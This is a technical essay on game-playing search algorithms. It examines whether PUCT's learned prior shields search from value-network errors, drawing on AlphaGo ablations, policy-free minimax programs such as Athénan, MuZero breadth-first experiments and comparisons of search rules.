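Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, describe a tendency to overlook refutations as a general weakness of PUCT, especially tactical replies that were rare in self-play. They used a language model to write and improve search code for many games, and some of the programs contained possible remedies.

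The version they analyse most closely changes two things that affect unlikely moves. It adds random noise to the priors at the root, starting at a weight of 20 per cent and shrinking to zero by the end of the search. It also gives untried moves a milder default value at first. On a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win), that default is

0.5 − √(1 − P(a)) × (0.1 + 0.4 N/(100 + N))

N is the number of visits to the position. For a move with a prior near zero, the default starts at 0.4, slightly worse than an even position, and falls towards 0 as N grows.

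Neither change does much for R in the earlier example. Noise at the root changes the priors of the program's own moves, while R is one move deeper. The default for R falls below the value of the opponent's favourite reply (-0.3 to the opponent, or 0.35 on this scale) after about 14 visits. With c = 1.25, the favourite still has a bonus of about 0.25 at that point, so the search would normally still be visiting it. As the default falls further, the search takes longer to reach R. Changing the default should help more with replies that have moderate priors, which the search can reach before the default has fallen far.

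Li and colleagues tested their evolved searches with neural networks in 17 games. On a rating scale that compresses differences, the evolved searches averaged 508.91 and PUCT averaged 508.05. The evolved searches ranked above PUCT in 52.9 per cent of the games, with a standard error of 8.0 points, so neither was clearly better. When human-readable code replaced the networks as the source of priors and evaluations, the evolved searches ranked above PUCT in 65.2 per cent of the games used to develop them and 62.2 per cent of 19 others.

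Removing any one component from the main evolved version made it weaker in the neural-network games, which is some evidence that its noise and default value were useful. But ratings don't measure whether a search found more refutations, and the networks were small and weak. In chess, adding search to one of these networks produced only repetition draws against the same network without search, because its evaluations barely changed from one quiet move to the next. With evaluations that flat, the search has little basis for preferring a refutation even after trying it.

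## What happens when the prior is weakened or removed

The claim's third premise is that a search without the prior would exploit the value network's errors. AlphaGo's developers came close to testing this in 2016 by playing versions of the program with different parts missing against one another and against other Go programs.

### AlphaGo without its policy network

In three of these versions, Silver and colleagues removed the policy network and left the search with a much weaker prior from a linear formula, which scores moves by simple features such as the pattern of stones around a point. AlphaGo normally uses this prior only as a placeholder until the policy network has finished calculating. A simpler formula of the same kind predicted 24 per cent of expert moves, against about 55 per cent for the policy network, so the weak prior was still far better than chance among 250 legal moves.

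The table gives Elo ratings with 5 seconds per move.

| How the program evaluated positions | With the policy network | With the weak prior | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 | 522 |
| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 | 959 |
| Both | 2890 | 2077 | 813 |

Weakening the prior did the least damage where the value network was the only evaluator. It would have done the most damage there if the prior mainly served to stop the search from exploiting the value network's errors. Search with the weak prior and the value network also won 70 per cent of its games against the policy network playing without search, so searching improved play overall despite any errors it exploited.

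AlphaGo's value network may have been unusually hard to exploit, because every position in its training data came right after a random legal move. Playouts also need a good prior because their results are noisy. Each one returns only a win or a loss, so in an even position the average of 100 playouts still has a standard error of about 0.1. A search that spreads its playouts over many moves can hardly distinguish between those moves, and it tends to pick one whose playouts happened to go well. This is the optimizer's curse again, so part of the larger loss with playouts may also be evaluator exploitation, though not of a neural network.

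The ratings are also less exact than they look. With the value network as the only evaluator, the version with the policy network won every game against the version without it, but they played so few games that the 95 per cent interval for its win rate starts at 78 per cent, which is compatible with a gap of only 220 points. The 70 per cent result has an interval from 52 to 84 per cent. The version with the weak prior and both evaluators was rated 560 points above the policy network alone, which implies that it would win 96 per cent of their games, but it won 52 per cent, with an interval from 35 to 67 per cent.

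With the policy network, the value-only program used two graphics processors for the policy and six to evaluate positions. When the policy network was removed, all eight evaluated positions, which should have reduced the loss in strength. The effect was probably small, since doubling the processors from four to eight in a separate test added only 40 points to the full program's rating.

A more basic problem is that a rating measures exploitation only indirectly. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* describes an AlphaZero program that played four-in-a-row well but failed 93 per cent of a set of puzzles. A program can therefore win most of its games even if its search goes wrong in many positions that seldom come up in those games.

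### A stronger policy can be a worse prior

Silver and colleagues also tested weaker policy networks. One version received fewer input features and predicted 47.6 per cent of expert moves instead of 55.4, while running at the same speed. It won 25 per cent of games against the normal network when neither used search, and 15 per cent when both used AlphaGo's full search, so search didn't make up for the poorer prior. A less weakened version, which predicted 54.7 per cent of expert moves, won 30 per cent of games without search and 34 per cent with it. The paper gives no intervals for these figures.

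A prior that predicts expert moves well can still weaken search if it is slow to compute. A larger network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69 per cent of games without search but 5 per cent with it, because each prediction took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

AlphaGo's self-play policy beat its human-trained policy in more than 80 per cent of games without search, but was a worse prior for the search. The value network gave better results when trained on games finished by the self-play policy than on games finished by the human-trained one. If the developers were right that the human-trained policy helped the search by suggesting more varied moves, a good prior has to include enough alternatives for the search to correct the policy's mistakes. This function is separate from keeping the search away from the evaluator's mistakes.

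Another possible explanation of the result favours the claim about the prior. The human-trained policy had played all the moves leading to each position in the value network's training data except the last, which was random. With that policy as its prior, the search would therefore reach positions more like those the value network had learned from. Testing both priors with a second value network, trained on positions the self-play policy had reached, would help separate the two explanations.

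### Programs that search without a policy

Quentin Cohen-Solal's programs have no policy network. They use unbounded minimax, which repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. At the end of that line, the search evaluates the position after every legal move and passes the values back up the tree, taking the best one for whichever side is to play. The search evaluates unlikely moves as soon as likely ones, so these programs should be very exposed to the optimizer's curse.

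The value network learns through a variant called Descent, which extends each line until the game ends. *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) explains that Descent learns from all the positions in the search tree, while an AlphaZero-style program takes one training target from each search. The value network therefore also trains on moves that the search considered and rejected.

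In *Minimax Strikes Back*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2020) matched this search against Polygames, an AlphaZero-style program that uses PUCT. The Polygames networks had come first or second at a 2020 tournament after training for 5 to 7 days on 100 to 300 graphics processors. The Descent networks had trained for 30 days on about a quarter of one processor. The table shows how often the program without a policy won. Each entry covers 600 games, and draws don't count as wins.

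| Thinking time per move | Breakthrough (%) | Othello, 8×8 (%) | Othello, 10×10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66 | 97 | 98 |
| 5 seconds | 46 | 94 | 79 |
| 15 seconds | 35 | 71 | 71 |

Polygames lost most of the 1.5-second games, even though it had about 3.25 seconds per move. A program can therefore play very well by searching with a learned evaluator and no policy.

The win rates fall as thinking time rises. This could be because longer searches found more overrated lines, but Polygames may instead have made better use of the extra time. Playing the policy-free program against itself, with 15 seconds for one side and 1.5 for the other, would show whether longer searches made it play worse.

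Playing the move the search selected most often, instead of the one with the highest value, can protect a program that has no prior, though not in every case. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) introduced a "safe" version that does this. Both versions build the same tree, so they differ only in how they choose the final move. In 10×10 Othello at 1.5 seconds, the safe version won 98 per cent of games against Polygames and the other won 71 per cent. The gap was smaller in 8×8 Othello, at 97 to 90, and nearly absent in Breakthrough. In one set of Hex games the safe version did worse, winning 61 per cent while the other won 72 per cent.

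Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also tried UCT, the older rule without a prior, and varied its exploration constant. In Hex, using Polygames's own networks, a version with no exploration bonus won 73 per cent of games against one with a constant of 1 when both ran 94 simulations, and 65 per cent when both ran 1,600. The version without a bonus played better even though it follows the evaluator as closely as it can, which should make exploitation of the evaluator's errors worse. These results suggest that spreading simulations evenly, as a uniform prior encourages, can do more harm than trusting the evaluator. Anyone who tests a program with a uniform prior should therefore retune c before blaming the value network for the loss.

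Cohen-Solal's later program, Athénan, combines these methods. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) reports that it had won 48 gold medals in five appearances at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs, and had beaten many reimplementations of AlphaZero. Stockfish also evaluates chess positions with a neural network but has no policy network. It uses alpha-beta search (an efficient form of minimax) and hand-designed rules for which moves to examine first or skip.

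None of this shows that AlphaZero could do without its prior, because Athénan differs from AlphaZero in its training, search and final choice of move, and its evaluator was trained without a policy from the start.

### MuZero's value network without the prior

The result that best supports the third premise comes from single-player tasks. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero normally and then replaced its tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior. Breadth-first search evaluates the state after every available action, then all the states one step further on, and so on until its budget runs out. The program then takes the action with the highest value.

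Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when the search used an exact simulator of the task, so that the value network was the only learned part. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has five actions, so a search budget of five evaluates each action once. Choosing the best-rated action was much worse than following the policy without search. Too little search can't explain this, because the policy alone doesn't look ahead at all.

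Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions with low priors, but they didn't measure this. Errors of equal size everywhere could also have caused the collapse. A wasted step in Sokoban often does little harm, so the true values after different actions can be nearly equal, and small errors can rank the wrong action first. Under both explanations the search exploits the value network's errors, but only the first requires the network to be more accurate near the play it was trained on.

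This result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' test of MuZero, in which the learned prior's advantage over a uniform one shrank quickly as searches in an exact simulator grew longer. Their search evaluated new states by playing random actions and adding up the real rewards, whereas the breadth-first search relied on the value network. Exact rules evidently don't protect a search much if it still relies on a learned evaluator a step or two ahead.

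Longer searches could lower scores even with the prior in place. In a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, on mazes unlike those in training, scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations with the exact simulator and at 125 with the learned model. Hamrick and colleagues argue that the decline was gentler than with breadth-first search only because the prior kept the search closer to the policy. PUCT's penalty is about a fifth as strong after 3,125 simulations as after 125, which fits their explanation.

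They also tied the search more tightly to the policy during training by drawing moves beyond the root directly from the policy instead of using PUCT. This weakened the learned policy in 9×9 Go but made no difference in the other tasks. In Go, then, the search needs to be able to depart from the policy deep in the tree, perhaps because the policy often underrates the best replies there.

Search after training mattered less than these failures might suggest. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, an agent that searched only during training had a median score of 90. Search after training was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, but it added little in most other tasks. The breadth-first tests left out Go, so they don't show how much a MuZero-style evaluator's errors would hurt a search that also considers an opponent's replies.

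### The same networks under different search rules

In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (October 2026), Oren and colleagues compared PUCT, the Gumbel method and their own uncertainty-weighted formula without changing the networks. They played the three search rules against one another in 9×9 Go and chess, with 8 to 256 simulations per move, and tested each rule with and without the extra network output for the values of individual moves. PUCT was the weakest in almost every comparison.

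All the versions used the same prior, so the comparison tests ways of combining a prior with a program's values. It was somewhat uneven because the networks had been trained with the Gumbel method, and the researchers tuned their own formula in 9×9 Go at 64 simulations but left PUCT at its usual settings. They warn that each method's settings should depend on the length of the search.

The effect of the extra output on PUCT is better evidence about exploitation. Normally, every untried move at a position has the same default value. With a separate estimate for each, PUCT is quicker to try unlikely moves that look good, including those the network overrates. If the long wait before a first visit had been an important protection, shortening it should have made PUCT weaker. Instead, PUCT gained much more strength than the standard Gumbel method did. The extra output may have helped mainly by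 replacing a poor default value, which can greatly weaken a Go program, as Cazenave's games showed. Even so, any harm from visiting overrated moves sooner was smaller than the benefit.

Oren and colleagues also offer some evidence for the second premise. For 8,192 opening positions in 9×9 Go, they compared the extra output's estimate for each move with the value network's evaluation of the resulting position. The differences varied more for moves that the search examined less. This suggests that the estimates are noisier for such moves, although the comparison measures disagreement between two learned estimates rather than error against the true result.

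### Other possible sources of resistance

AlphaZero may resist its evaluator's errors partly because of features unrelated to the prior. To measure each one's contribution, researchers would have to change that feature alone and record how far the chosen move's estimated value exceeds its true value. Exact solvers can supply the true value in small games and endgames.

**Exact rules and real endings.** The rules give AlphaZero the correct position after any series of moves and the true result at the end of a game, but few simulations reach the end from the opening of a 150-move game of Go. AlphaGo's playouts brought real endings into every evaluation. Adding them to the value network raised AlphaGo's rating by 713 points with the policy network and 422 with the weak prior. Part of that gain probably came from combining two evaluators that make different mistakes, since a playout's result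 depends on the poor moves in it. *Minibal* (2026) describes how Athénan makes further use of real endings by marking each position whose value the search has established exactly, so that it can distinguish known results from estimates when making decisions.

To isolate the effect of scoring finished games by the rules, a researcher could have the value network score them instead and leave the rest of the search unchanged. Replacing the rules with a learned model, as in MuZero, would test the effect of using the rules to compute the position after each move.

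DeepMind argued that averaging over many positions cancels errors that minimax would carry up to the root. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's results give this argument little support. In Hex, with their best network and 1.5 seconds per move, minimax won 51 per cent of games against a former champion program, while UCT, which averages, won 46 per cent at its best setting. But the network had learned from minimax values, which may have favoured minimax.

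Averaging also has a weakness, which Oren and colleagues call a winner's curse. A move gets many visits partly because its early evaluations happened to be high, so its average stays biased longer than it would if visits were independent of evaluations. A clean test would keep the network and tree fixed and recompute the values at the root by each method.

Overestimates accumulate in a single-player task because the search picks whatever looks best at every step, but in a two-player game the opponent makes every second choice and picks what looks worst for the program.

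Suppose there are 10 moves at each of two steps, all the resulting positions are worth 0, and the evaluator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one player makes both choices, the search picks the highest of 100 estimates, which is about 0.25 too high on average. If an opponent makes the second choice, the search picks the highest of 10 minimums, which is about 0.07 too low on average. The opponent's choice also reduces the random variation between the program's moves by about 40 per cent, so errors are less likely to make a bad move look best.

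This protection depends on the search examining the opponent's replies, and a low prior can prevent that. Researchers could measure the protection by sampling the opponent's moves in the tree from the policy, ignoring their evaluations, and checking whether the program overrates its chosen moves more.

A program trained on games it searched without a prior would play more of the moves it overrates, and the results of those games might correct its value network's overestimates. This could explain why Athénan succeeded while MuZero collapsed.

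| How the evaluator learned | Search with a policy | Search without a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alongside a policy | AlphaZero and MuZero play strongly | MuZero with breadth-first search does worse than its policy alone |
| Without a policy | AVI's evaluator makes fewer mistakes than AlphaZero's in AlphaZero's own search | Athénan and AVI play well |

AVI, Boige and colleagues' method, looks one move ahead and sometimes plays random moves during training. AlphaGo with its weak prior falls somewhere between the two columns, and its evaluator's training included some random moves.

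The comparison covers different games and programs, so the pattern could have other causes. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of the same program, one with its usual prior and one with a uniform prior, then run each copy's evaluator in searches with each prior. If the uniform prior caused much more overrating with the first evaluator than with the second, the prior would be protecting the search from errors that training with a prior had left uncorrected. A third search, with the usual probabilities shuffled among the legal moves, would show how much of the protection comes just from considering fewer moves.
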